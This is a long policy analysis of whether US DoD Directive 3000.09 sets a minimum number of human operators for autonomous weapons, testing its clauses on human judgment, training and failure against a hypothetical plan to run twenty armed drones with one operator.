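# Does DoD Directive 3000.09 Set a Minimum Number of Operators for Autonomous Weapons?

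## The directive and what a minimum staffing rule would be

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that carry out some or all of an attack by themselves. It covers their design, testing, purchase and use in combat. The department wrote it to reduce the risk of unintended engagements, in which a weapon strikes people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. Its best-known requirement is that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

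Autonomy changes how many people a weapon needs. A remotely piloted aircraft occupies at least one pilot. An aircraft that finds and attacks targets by itself needs only someone to watch it, and one person may be able to watch several. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the American arms company Anduril advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". Does the directive set a minimum number of operators for a given number of weapons?

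The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), sets no required number of operators, no operator-to-vehicle ratio (how many weapons one operator supervises, such as 1:4 or 1:20) and no workload limit. Several clauses could still count indirectly against a small crew, including those on human judgment and operator training. The senior review could do the same. It requires three top Pentagon officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, when the department makes them available for operational use.

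### What kind of rule a directive is

A directive is an internal order of the department. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, sets the rules for directives in its instruction *DoW Issuances Program* (2026). A directive sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority among the department's components, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must approve it. Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 as Deputy Secretary. It applies to the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations) and every other body within the department, but it does not list manufacturers or other government agencies. To direct the public or another agency, the department has to publish a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations.

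A squadron commander who wants a smaller crew will therefore encounter the directive mostly through training, doctrine and TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures, a unit's written methods for using a weapon). The military departments must develop these from the directive, and combatant commanders must follow both the directive and the TTPs when they use the weapon.

Under the 2026 instruction, a directive should run to no more than 12 pages and contain no procedures, which belong in instructions and manuals. The 2023 directive predates that rule. It is about twice as long and includes a review procedure with a flow chart, so practice has been looser than the present rule. Even so, the department would normally put a crew ratio for one type of aircraft in a lower document, so its absence from the directive is only weak evidence that no such ratio exists anywhere.

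A directive is also easier to change than a statute. Only Congress can amend or repeal an act of Congress, but the department can revise or cancel its own directive. It must let the affected components comment and have lawyers review the draft, but the office in charge can send the draft up for approval over a component's objection, with the disagreement noted. The Secretary can also make policy by memorandum, outside this process, and the public cannot ordinarily read such memorandums on the department's website. A looser or stricter rule on operators could therefore take effect without appearing in the published directive.

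The Department of Defense expects to update or cancel its directives within ten years, so age alone can prompt a revision. The department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists the requirement to reissue directives within certain periods as one reason for the 2023 edition.

The department mostly enforces the directive itself. If the senior reviewers refuse a weapon, the department may not develop or field it, though the Deputy Secretary can waive their review for urgent military need. Commanders can overrule subordinates who depart from the approved way of using a weapon, and the department's Inspector General, who is independent by statute, can audit and investigate. But the directive contains no penalties and gives nobody outside the department a right to complain of a breach, so a civilian injured by an understaffed weapon would find little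 in it to rely on in court.

Members of Congress can press the department on autonomous weapons, as Senator Gallego (2026) did in June 2026 by sending it a list of questions, including one about safeguards for civilians in countries that host American forces. A letter like this cannot by itself change the size of a crew. Congress could write a crew minimum into a statute if it wanted one that the department could not drop.

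The directive requires those who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war and applicable treaties, which would still apply if the department cancelled the directive. But the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is the department's own policy, and the department can reword it.

The department issued the directive in November 2012, made a minor change in May 2017 and reissued it in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quoted an official who called the reissue "a clarification, not a major change". In June 2026 President Trump ordered a further update in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026).

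### Three classes of weapon

The department classifies weapons by how much of the decision to attack they leave to a person. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still perform other functions by itself, such as tracking and ranking targets, choosing when to fire, or homing in at the end. "Fire and forget" missiles qualify if the crew's methods make it likely that the missile will find only the intended target when its seeker switches on. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a small drone that circles until it dives onto a target and explodes), also qualify. Just Security describes operators flying it for most of the mission and giving up control only for the final dive, when its guidance could follow the chosen target even if the data link failed.

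Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, is arguably one, because it detects and attacks enemy radars and no operator has to choose the particular radar.

Some autonomous weapons let a person step in, and the department calls these operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. The operator must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones in roughly these terms, with an "operator on the loop". But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final call on each target, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous as its users ran it. The same aircraft can therefore fall into either class, depending on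 what its users let it do.

Crew size has a different effect in each class. A semi-autonomous weapon does not attack until its operator approves the target. If one person has to approve targets for too many aircraft, some aircraft will circle idle and some targets will escape. This hurts the mission but rarely endangers bystanders, though rushed approvals can. An operator-supervised weapon attacks unless someone stops it, so with too few people watching, some attacks will go ahead unmonitored. A minimum crew size therefore matters most for operator-supervised weapons.

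The boundary between the classes depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". The department's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a type, such as one model of tank. Some cases are hard to classify. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether drones that hunt the tanks one by one are still attacking the group that the operator chose.

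### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a unit has twenty armed uncrewed aircraft. Each can select and attack military vehicles by itself, but only inside an area the unit set beforehand. An operator watches the aircraft on a screen and can abort any attack. The department approved the system with five operators, each supervising four aircraft (1:4). The unit now proposes to run all twenty with one operator (1:20). Nothing else would change, including the aircraft, the software, the kinds of target and the area.

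Under the directive these aircraft are autonomous. "Military vehicles" is a general class, so an operator who sends the aircraft into a marked area has not selected a specific target group. The aircraft are also operator-supervised, at least on paper, because an operator can abort an attack. It is less clear that they remain so with one operator. If all twenty aircraft attack at about the same moment, each of the five original operators has four attacks to check, while a lone operator has twenty. The abort button would still work, but the lone operator may not have time to decide whether to press it.

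The unit could try to avoid the autonomous classification by having the operator choose each formation before an aircraft attacks it. That would change how the weapon is used and give the lone operator more to do.

### Three kinds of floor

A rule against understaffing can take several forms, and people who ask whether the directive sets a "minimum" do not always mean the same one.

The most literal form is a staffing floor, which fixes a minimum number of people for a given number of weapons. If the rule required one operator for every four vehicles, the unit's plan would fail, since twenty aircraft would need five operators. An inspector could check compliance from a crew list. But a fixed ratio doesn't vary with circumstances. One person may be able to manage twenty aircraft over open sea with one warship in sight, but not four over a town full of civilian lorries. The drafters would also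 have to settle questions such as whether a supervisor who can take over a console counts as an operator, and whether aircraft on their way home still need one.

A workload floor is a rule about how much each operator has to handle, and it can take the form of a cap. Suppose no operator may be responsible for more than four attacks at the same time. If all twenty aircraft can attack at once, the unit needs 20 ÷ 4 = 5 operators, the same answer as before. If the unit changes the software so that no more than four aircraft ever attack together, one operator satisfies the cap. The required number of operators therefore depends on the weapon and the mission.

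The other version of a workload floor is a performance test, in which the unit must show that the operator can manage the load. Testers might give one trained operator twenty aircraft in a realistic exercise, include some wrong targets, and count how many of the attacks on them the operator stops in time. The unit's plan would pass or fail on the result. Such a test comes closest to addressing the worry behind the question, but it is expensive. Its value also depends on the pass mark and on how hard the testers make the exercise, since a crew that copes on a quiet range may not cope at night under jamming.

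The last form is a review requirement, under which someone with authority must examine and approve the crew plan. This ensures a signature and usually a written record, which helps if anybody later asks who accepted the risk. But it doesn't ensure any particular crew size unless the reviewers also have a standard to apply, and it catches a reduction in crew only if the reduction itself requires a new review. If a unit approved for five operators can move to one without asking again, the approval offers little protection.

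A service could combine these forms by requiring a performance test and then writing the ratio that passed it into the weapon's TTPs, where it would be the minimum staffing for that weapon until someone repeated the test. In the hypothetical case, the 1:4 crew might have come about this way, or it might only reflect the number of consoles the manufacturer supplied. The unit's commander would have very different reasons to hesitate before sending four of the five operators elsewhere, depending on which was true.

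## What the 2012 and 2023 texts say about operators

The 2023 text still governs the unit's plan to put one operator in charge of twenty aircraft. The Pentagon was still revising that text after UN talks on autonomous weapons in early September 2026, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays Washington Post reporting. The 2012 text is no longer in force, but comparing it with the 2023 text shows which words about operators the drafters kept and which they changed.

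The 2023 update changed little. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, agreed with the Pentagon that it was a clarification, mainly of the review process. According to Kahn, many people believed that the 2012 text banned certain weapons, when it only specified which weapons needed an extra review. Some Pentagon leaders treated that review as a barrier to building autonomous weapons at all. People could easily misread the directive as setting a minimum number of operators too, so the exact wording matters.

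### Design and interface

Under the human judgment standard in paragraph 1.2.a, the department must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of ...". The 2012 sentence is the same except that it uses "shall" where the 2023 sentence uses "will". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that "shall" indicates a legal obligation, whereas "will" suggests only that something is certain to happen. A Pentagon official replied that the change was unintentional and followed the department's style rule against using "shall". The drafters removed the word from the whole document, including the paragraph on public affairs, which supports the official's account. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, also treats the sentence as unchanged.

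The sentence governs the design of the weapon. A manufacturer can satisfy it with a working abort control and a screen that shows enough for a person to decide, and the unit's plan changes neither. Although the sentence uses the plural "operators," the glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so one person can be the operator of any number of aircraft. The definition excludes software, so if the unit replaced four operators with a program that filtered alerts for the fifth, it would have only one operator.

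This paragraph is also hard to read as setting a general ratio because it covers weapons that nobody supervises. A rule of one operator for every four weapons would make little sense for a weapon designed to work without an operator. Any minimum would have to be based on weapons that rely on a supervisor to stop mistakes.

Paragraph 2.9.a offers more support to an opponent of the unit's plan. The 2023 text requires the military departments to develop weapons that allow appropriate human judgment, including through employment concepts (plans for how a unit will use the weapon), doctrine, TTPs and training. The 2012 counterpart listed the same items without connecting them to human judgment. A crew ratio would normally appear in an employment concept or in TTPs. The opponent can therefore argue that the 1:4 crew was part of how the Department of Defense provided for human judgment, and that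 a service which rewrites the method for 1:20 must show that the new one provides for it too. However, this argument doesn't establish a minimum number of operators, and it is much weaker if nobody wrote the ratio down.

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) of the 2023 text requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing. The 2012 text mentioned only time. According to Scharre, the added reference to geography means that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits of time and place. The 2012 text also required the weapon only to "seek" input, so a weapon that requested input, received no reply and continued could arguably have complied. Under the 2023 wording, it must receive the input before continuing.

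Suppose six of the twenty aircraft reach their time limit together while closing on targets. Each can wait one minute for an answer, and an operator needs 20 seconds to give one. Five operators, each taking at most two requests, can answer all six within 40 seconds. A single operator can answer only three in the minute, so the other three aircraft must break off. With the smaller crew, the unit loses three attacks, but it breaches nothing, because an aircraft that breaks off has done what the paragraph requires.

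This protection has gaps. An aircraft that mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, inside its area and on time, will not request input, because it has detected nothing wrong. This paragraph of the directive also does not specify what counts as "operator input". Under its wording alone, a hurried operator who presses "continue" six times without looking has supplied it.

Paragraph 1.2.a(3) of the 2023 text requires the human-machine interface, meaning the screens and controls a person uses to operate the weapon, to be readily understandable to trained operators. It must also give them transparent feedback on the state of the system and clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions. The 2012 requirements were almost the same, except that they called for "traceable" feedback. The 2023 text also adds an example of how to make the interface understandable, which is to show clearly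 which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.

A smaller crew could cause a breach here even if the software stays the same, because each operator may have to watch more aircraft. A screen that shows four aircraft clearly may show twenty as a crowd of overlapping symbols. The paragraph does not set how many aircraft a display must handle, so the unit could reply that the interface passed its tests and has not changed. Even if the display copes with twenty, the operator may lack the time to act. The paragraph's stated purpose is for operators to make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets", but its requirements cover only the equipment, not how much time the operator has for each decision.

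Under the 2012 directive, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms had to be designed so that they could not choose new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The 2023 directive dropped this rule, although the change may matter little in practice. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails would have an autonomous mode, so it would not qualify for the exemption from senior review given to semi-autonomous weapons. The 2012 rule would not have applied to the lone operator's aircraft anyway, because they are autonomous from the start.

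### Care and training

Paragraph 1.2.b requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to take "appropriate care" and to obey the law of war, any applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (orders that set out when forces may fire). The 2012 text used "must" where the 2023 text uses "will". The ban on "shall" doesn't explain this change, since the 2023 text still uses "must" for the senior approvals. But it uses "will" for most of its obligations, including the duty to test weapons, so appropriate care is probably as binding as before.

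Unlike the design standard, this paragraph applies directly to the commander who orders the change from 1:4 to 1:20. If an exercise had shown that a lone operator failed to catch half of the wrong targets, a commander who went ahead anyway would struggle to claim appropriate care. Without such evidence the commander's position is less clear, because the directive does not define "appropriate care". According to Just Security, "appropriate levels" of judgment has no formal definition either.

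The reference to safety rules may matter more. The 2012 glossary did not define them, but the 2023 glossary defines them as guidance from a competent authority on safety issues that present "significant mishap risk". If the authority responsible for these aircraft wrote "no more than four per operator" into their safety rules, a unit that assigned 20 to one operator would breach paragraph 1.2.b, however "appropriate" was interpreted. The same would be true if the limit were in the rules of engagement. In either case, the directive would enforce a staffing minimum set elsewhere.

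The 2023 directive also incorporates the department's 2020 AI ethical principles, two of which concern operators. Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in using AI, and the department must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. A working abort control would seem to satisfy the second principle, even if its only user is busy with another aircraft.

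The two texts are nearly identical on training. Under paragraph 2.9.b(7), the military departments must certify that they have trained operators in the system's capabilities and in its doctrine, tactics, techniques and procedures. The training must equip operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Suppose a lone operator was certified on a course that taught the method for four aircraft. If the service then changes the method to cover twenty, the certification no longer matches the method the operator uses. A fair reading would require new training, so a unit that cut its crew before retraining the remaining operators could breach this paragraph.

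The service could cure that breach by running a course for 1:20 and issuing new certificates. It would then have certified the operator's training without showing that the operator can stop wrong attacks by twenty aircraft. A strict reader might reasonably answer that training someone "to exercise" judgment succeeds only if the person can then exercise it. But the paragraph sets no test or pass mark, and the service that wants the smaller crew issues the certificates.

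Paragraph 2.9.b(8) requires the same departments to periodically review training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures, so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions. Reviewers who watched a lone operator during a simultaneous attack would probably notice the overload. But the paragraph covers the limits of the autonomy, not those of the person supervising it, and it sets no interval between reviews.

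An operator may also have to watch unarmed platforms, which both editions exclude from the directive's scope. If the lone operator of twenty armed aircraft also had to watch ten unarmed scout drones, the scouts would take up the same person's time. Under a rule that counted only weapons per operator, the ratio would still be 1:20, although the person was watching thirty aircraft.

### Crew numbers and workforce rules

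Neither text contains the words "workload", "manning", "manpower", "crew" or "fatigue", and "ratio" appears only inside longer words such as "operation". "Attention" does not appear in the 2012 text and appears twice in the 2023 text, neither time about operators. The Department of Defense wants testing standards written "with particular attention to" unintended engagements, and requests for senior review sent to the attention of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

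The reference lists in the 2012 and 2023 texts include no titles about manpower or human systems integration, the part of weapons acquisition that deals with crew numbers, skills, training, workload and safety. The 2012 list has seven documents and the 2023 list has fifteen, on subjects such as cybersecurity, military training, arms transfers and the law of war. A document with a general title, such as one on acquisition, may still contain rules on crews.

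Paragraph 2.3.f of the 2023 directive requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to develop certification, talent management and courses for the people who test these weapons. Scharre welcomed this new requirement because the department cannot do the testing that the directive calls for without qualified people. The directive does not set a minimum number of testers or operators.

Section 5.2 sets out who may serve on the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which supports the officials who carry out the senior review. Members must be federal employees or active-duty service members. The group includes representatives of the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices, and of several Joint Staff directorates. The directorate that handles force structure, resources and assessment is the most likely member to ask how many people a weapon needs. The Under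 Secretary for Personnel and Readiness is not represented.

That Under Secretary appears in the 2023 directive only in paragraph 2.4, which covers policy on training for individuals, units and staffs. The office had the same job in the 2012 text. Neither edition makes it responsible for deciding how many operators a weapon needs, or for objecting when a service proposes fewer, though other department rules may give it a say over crew numbers.

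The only minimums in the text apply to machines. Paragraph 2.3.b, also new in 2023, calls for "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy in weapon systems". Scharre expects these to help determine how safe and reliable an autonomous weapon must be before the department approves it. The thresholds could affect crews indirectly, since better software leaves fewer mistakes for an operator to catch. Paragraph 2.3.c calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, which can include the interface. Officials could use this paragraph to require that one trained operator can abort a given number of simultaneous attacks, but they do not have to.

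### Operator error as a cause of failure

The strongest indirect argument against the unit's plan depends on the glossary. Paragraph 1.2.a(1) requires testing, training, doctrine and TTPs that together give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure. An operator who fails to notice a wrong target because they are watching nineteen other aircraft has made a human error. The department must therefore minimise the chance of that error, so a plan that greatly increases it looks like a breach.

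Under the 2023 text, operator errors caused by overload count as failures. That text added a sentence explaining what minimising failure means, and it measures failure by unintended engagements. If an aircraft strikes a civilian lorry that nobody meant to attack, that is an unintended engagement whether the software or the operator was at fault. A defender of the plan could argue that the definition concerns a failure of "the system" to perform as intended and that the operator is not part of the system, so an aircraft that attacks as designed has worked even if the operator fails to step in. This argument was stronger under the 2012 text, which lacked the added sentence.

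The same added sentence also weakens the argument. Minimising now means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the drafters made clear that it does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Scharre writes that zero failures is not expected. The 2012 text did not explain the term. Its requirement to "minimize failures" could have supported the claim that a unit must keep five operators because five are better than one. But the same reasoning would have required six operators, or ten, as long as each extra person caught a few more mistakes. The 2023 sentence removes that problem by letting the department stop at an acceptable level, which it does not specify.

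Suppose, using invented figures, that the aircraft begin 100 attacks and choose a wrong target in five of them. If the five-person crew stops four of the five, one wrong attack gets through. If the lone operator stops only two, three get through. The unit's plan would then triple the number of unintended engagements, but the directive contains no figure for judging whether three in 100 is acceptable. The unit could also improve the software so that the aircraft chose wrong targets in only two attacks out of 100. If the lone operator still stopped 40% of them, 1.2 wrong attacks would get through on average, close to the original crew's result.

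The paragraph also requires less certainty than it used to. In 2012 the tests, training and TTPs had to "ensure" that the weapon was robust. The 2023 text instead refers to "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. Human Rights Watch counted six uses of that phrase in the 2023 text and none in the old one. The department therefore need not prove that a lone operator will cope under the unit's plan. It needs enough evidence to be confident, and the directive does not specify how much that is.

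The 2023 text also changed the glossary's definition of "unintended engagement". The 2012 version covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, and the 2023 version covers force "against" people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording leaves out indirect harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure that then hurts civilians. The Pentagon official said the aim was to broaden the definition. The organisation's concern has some basis in the wording, but both versions also include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An attack that destroyed a water main beside a military lorry could therefore still count as an unintended engagement if the damage was unacceptable.

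The reference to what people intended matters more for crew size. The operator who sends the aircraft into the area intends them to attack military vehicles there, so an attack on a military vehicle the operator never saw on the screen is still intended. The definition covers attacks that hit the wrong target or do too much collateral damage, whether or not anyone was watching. The argument from failure therefore works against a smaller crew only if there is evidence that more of these attacks get through with fewer operators.

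### The operator clauses compared

The table applies the 2023 clauses to the unit's plan.

| Clause | What it demands | Could the crew cut breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a | A design that allows appropriate human judgment | Unlikely, because the design stays the same |
| 1.2.a(1)(b) | Attacks within set limits; otherwise the weapon stops or obtains operator input | No, as long as aircraft that get no answer break off |
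| 1.2.a(1)(c), with the glossary entries for "failure" and "unintended engagement" | Sufficient confidence that unintended engagements stay at acceptable levels | Yes, if overload pushes them above an acceptable level, but the directive gives no figure |
| 1.2.a(3) | An interface that trained operators readily understand | Possibly, if one person cannot follow twenty aircraft on the screen |
| 1.2.b | Appropriate care, and compliance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement | Yes, if those rules fix a ratio or the commander ignores evidence of overload |
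| 1.2.f | AI use that fits the ethical principles, including the ability to deactivate a system | Unlikely while the abort control works |
| 2.9.a | Employment concepts, TTPs and training that support human judgment | Possibly, if the service built them around 1:4 and has not replaced them |
| 2.9.b(7) | Certified training in the weapon and its TTPs | Yes, until the service retrains the operator for 1:20 |
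| 2.9.b(8) | Periodic review of training, TTPs and doctrine | Only if the service leaves the old material in place and never reviews it |
| 2.3.f, 2.4 and 5.2 | Qualified testers, training policy and working group membership | No |

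## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The operator clauses depend on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," which the directive never defines. To judge whether one operator for twenty aircraft meets that standard, a commander has to look at how the US government has explained the phrase elsewhere, mostly to foreign diplomats.

### How the government explains the phrase

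The fullest official account is a 2018 US working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. The American delegation called "appropriate" a flexible term and rejected any fixed level of human judgment for every context. It said the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

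Sometimes less human involvement is more appropriate. The delegation's examples were defensive weapons such as Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, and the Patriot air defence system. These weapons can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. If four missiles will reach a ship in 20 seconds and a gunner needs ten seconds for each, the gunner can stop only two. But Patriot has also accidentally shot down friendly aircraft. The delegation concluded from studies of those accidents that operator error is often the cause, and that better training and closer adherence to doctrine and to tactics, techniques and procedures could prevent it.

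The delegation also separated judgment from control. An operator who controls every part of a weapon may still exercise "little, if any" judgment if they only press a button by reflex to approve the software's recommendations. Automation can also improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which leaves the operator more time to understand the situation. The delegation's example of useful automation was an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to fly into the ground, then returns it to the pilot.

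The plan gives the lone operator five times as many aircraft and automates nothing new, so the operator has less time for each attack than before. The unit could cite the argument that software that flies the aircraft leaves the operator free to think about targets, but the software already flew the aircraft when there were five operators.

The 2018 paper explained the 2012 text. In 2024 the United States repeated that explanation almost word for word in a submission to the UN Secretary-General that quoted the 2023 text, so the government evidently thinks the phrase has kept its meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, also distinguishes judgment from manual control, and says the directive requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The number of operators is arguably part of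 "how", so someone has to decide it deliberately.

None of these documents amends the directive. American diplomats also had a reason to stress flexibility in 2018, because they were arguing against a treaty standard of "meaningful human control". Still, officials have held the same position under several presidents, and that position is the best available evidence of what the department means.

### Different levels for different settings

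*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) compares how human judgment works in several weapons. Michael Horowitz directed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, though he now writes as an academic. His examples include an air-to-air missile that finds its target with AI and that nobody can recall after launch, and a future uncrewed jet that a commander sends to attack enemy bombers. He thinks both involve human judgment because a commander authorises the attack beforehand. An autonomous tank is a harder case because it could meet a much wider range of targets and circumstances. He expects it would need a good deal of human oversight and a narrower mission. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly on a "cleaner" battlefield.

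Ray Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, is more sceptical but draws a similar line. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean but cannot replace human judgment in close ground combat. In 2009 his snipers, his machine-gun team and radio intercepts all indicated enemy fighters. He authorised his men to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A supporter of autonomy could cite the same story to show that people with good information also make terrible mistakes. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but he objects to letting the machine make the decision.

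The twenty aircraft fall between these cases. They fly, but they attack ground vehicles, and a civilian lorry can look much like a military one. If the appropriate level of human judgment depends on the setting, attacking these vehicles requires more of it than fighting bombers over the sea.

The variety of autonomous weapons is a good reason not to set one ratio of operators to weapons for all of them, but it doesn't show that any ratio is acceptable for a particular weapon in a particular place. Similarly, the right dose of a medicine varies from patient to patient, but a given patient can still receive too little. One can conclude that a single operator is too few for these aircraft over a busy town without knowing the right crew for every autonomous weapon.

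### Judgment before launch

American officials have long maintained that people exercise judgment well before a weapon fires. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), the U.S. delegation to the UN talks explained that it preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" because the relationship between human and machine extends throughout a weapon's development and use.

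Horowitz describes the requirement as an informed human decision before the use of force. The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and he says the drafters left it out on purpose. In his example of an uncrewed jet that finds and attacks bombers by itself, the commander who authorises the mission supplies the judgment and is responsible for the result.

The commander need not know about each target in advance. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, as one use of autonomy, engaging specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. The commander instead sets limits on the weapon. In 2018 the United States gave the example of a weapon programmed to operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, and compared using it to firing artillery at the same ground. Another example was a weapon that homes in on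 signals that civilian objects rarely emit, such as military radar frequencies.

Both examples depend on conditions that may not hold for the unit. Everything inside a headquarters complex is part of a military objective, so a mistake about one building matters less. But the unit's area may contain civilian traffic, and a marked boundary doesn't protect a lorry inside it. "Military vehicles" is also a vaguer target description than a radar frequency. The commander's judgment about where to send the aircraft therefore settles fewer of the important questions, and more depends on the software and whoever is watching.

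Facts can also change after launch. The delegation's example was a ceasefire reached after the authorisation but before the attack, which could make even a strike on an authorised target an unintended engagement. If a ceasefire takes effect while all twenty aircraft are searching, one person could presumably recall them with a single command. A column of refugees entering one corner of the area is harder to respond to, because someone has to notice it first.

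In its 2024 submission, the United States described draft rules it had proposed with six other countries on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. Under the draft, a combatant may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function should perform, how urgent the situation is and what alternatives exist. The draft also lists precautions that may be feasible, including monitoring the weapon and changing the time or place of its use. The rules do not define "appropriate", but they suggest what a careful commander would consider. If four trained operators are idle, using them is an obvious alternative to relying on the software and one person. That could change if the four are urgently needed elsewhere.

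### The objection that nothing can violate the standard

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic object that neither edition of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" is, and Human Rights Watch adds that neither makes clear who will determine it. Klare (2023) made the same complaint for the Arms Control Association in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. He thinks the undefined phrase has allowed officials to insist that the United States is not building "killer robots". He reads the 2023 text as a road map for winning approval, since a manufacturer can work through its requirements one by one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement.

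The objection is that, in the hypothetical case, a critic who calls 1:20 inappropriate has no figure to cite, and would have none at 1:50 or 1:200 either. The unit can always answer that the appropriate level of human judgment is lower in this context. A standard that allowed every such answer would not restrain anyone.

In 2018 the United States argued that technology changes so fast that detailed rules on human-machine interaction might soon be obsolete. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out a number, since a ratio chosen in 2012 would probably look arbitrary now. It is less convincing as a reason to leave out a method, because the department could require a performance test for each crew, which would not go out of date when the software improved.

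The claim that nothing can violate the standard is also too strong. The delegation itself described an operator who approves strikes by reflex as exercising almost no judgment. By the government's own account, then, a weapon would violate the standard if it gave its operator half a second to approve each strike and no other person made any real decision about the attack. The critics are right about the wide range of cases between that weapon and a well-staffed one, where most real disputes over crew size will fall.

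It is only partly clear who decides whether the level of human judgment is appropriate. Within the department, senior officials decide before approving the weapons that need their review, and commanders decide at the time of use.

Horowitz replied differently in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He said that the directive governs how the department develops and fields these weapons, while separate Pentagon policy and the law of war keep people involved in each use of force. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. This answers the fear that only one vague phrase prevents unsupervised killing, but it also concedes much of the critics' case, because it means the directive does less to keep people involved than its best-known sentence suggests. Schneider mentioned a future in which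 one person controls five drones, then fifty. Horowitz answered that ethical objections are not very persuasive if the weapon is more accurate than a tired 18-year-old and a human remains responsible. He did not suggest a limit on the number of drones.

The critics would prefer the word "control", which Human Rights Watch argues covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. A Pentagon official told the organisation that the 2023 drafters removed "control" from one passage partly because people kept asking how it differed from "judgment". A decision made before launch would be less likely to satisfy a control requirement, since a person who cannot stop an attack has no physical control over it. Such a requirement would therefore help the opponent of the unit's plan. But "meaningful human control" doesn't set a ratio of operators to weapons either, and officials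 would still have to work out when control stops being meaningful. Horowitz objects that the phrase implies more supervision than many existing guided missiles receive, let alone unguided weapons.

### Two readings of the invented case

A purposive reading interprets the standard by its aim, which is to have people make real decisions about force. Suppose all twenty aircraft begin attacks within the same minute and an operator needs 20 seconds to assess each one. A lone operator can assess three, and the other seventeen attacks go ahead without review. On this reading, the operator exercises no judgment over those seventeen, so the crew becomes too small somewhere between five operators and one.

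The purposive reading is right that the presence of a person with an abort button is not evidence of judgment, and the delegation's remark about reflexive button-pressing supports this. Horowitz also warned in the interview of automation bias, the tendency to trust an algorithm more than its reliability justifies. He was mainly concerned about senior commanders, but a hurried operator could easily show the same bias.

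Applied strictly, though, this reading rules out the crew that the department approved. Five operators can assess 15 attacks in the minute, so five of the 20 attacks still go ahead unseen. Assessing all 20 would take seven operators, since six can assess only 18. Someone who wants to keep the 1:4 crew and reject 1:20 must therefore say what share of attacks an operator has to see. Neither the directive nor the government's explanations give a share. The remark about button-pressing also fits these aircraft only loosely, because it concerns an operator whose approval the weapon needs, and these aircraft do not need approval.

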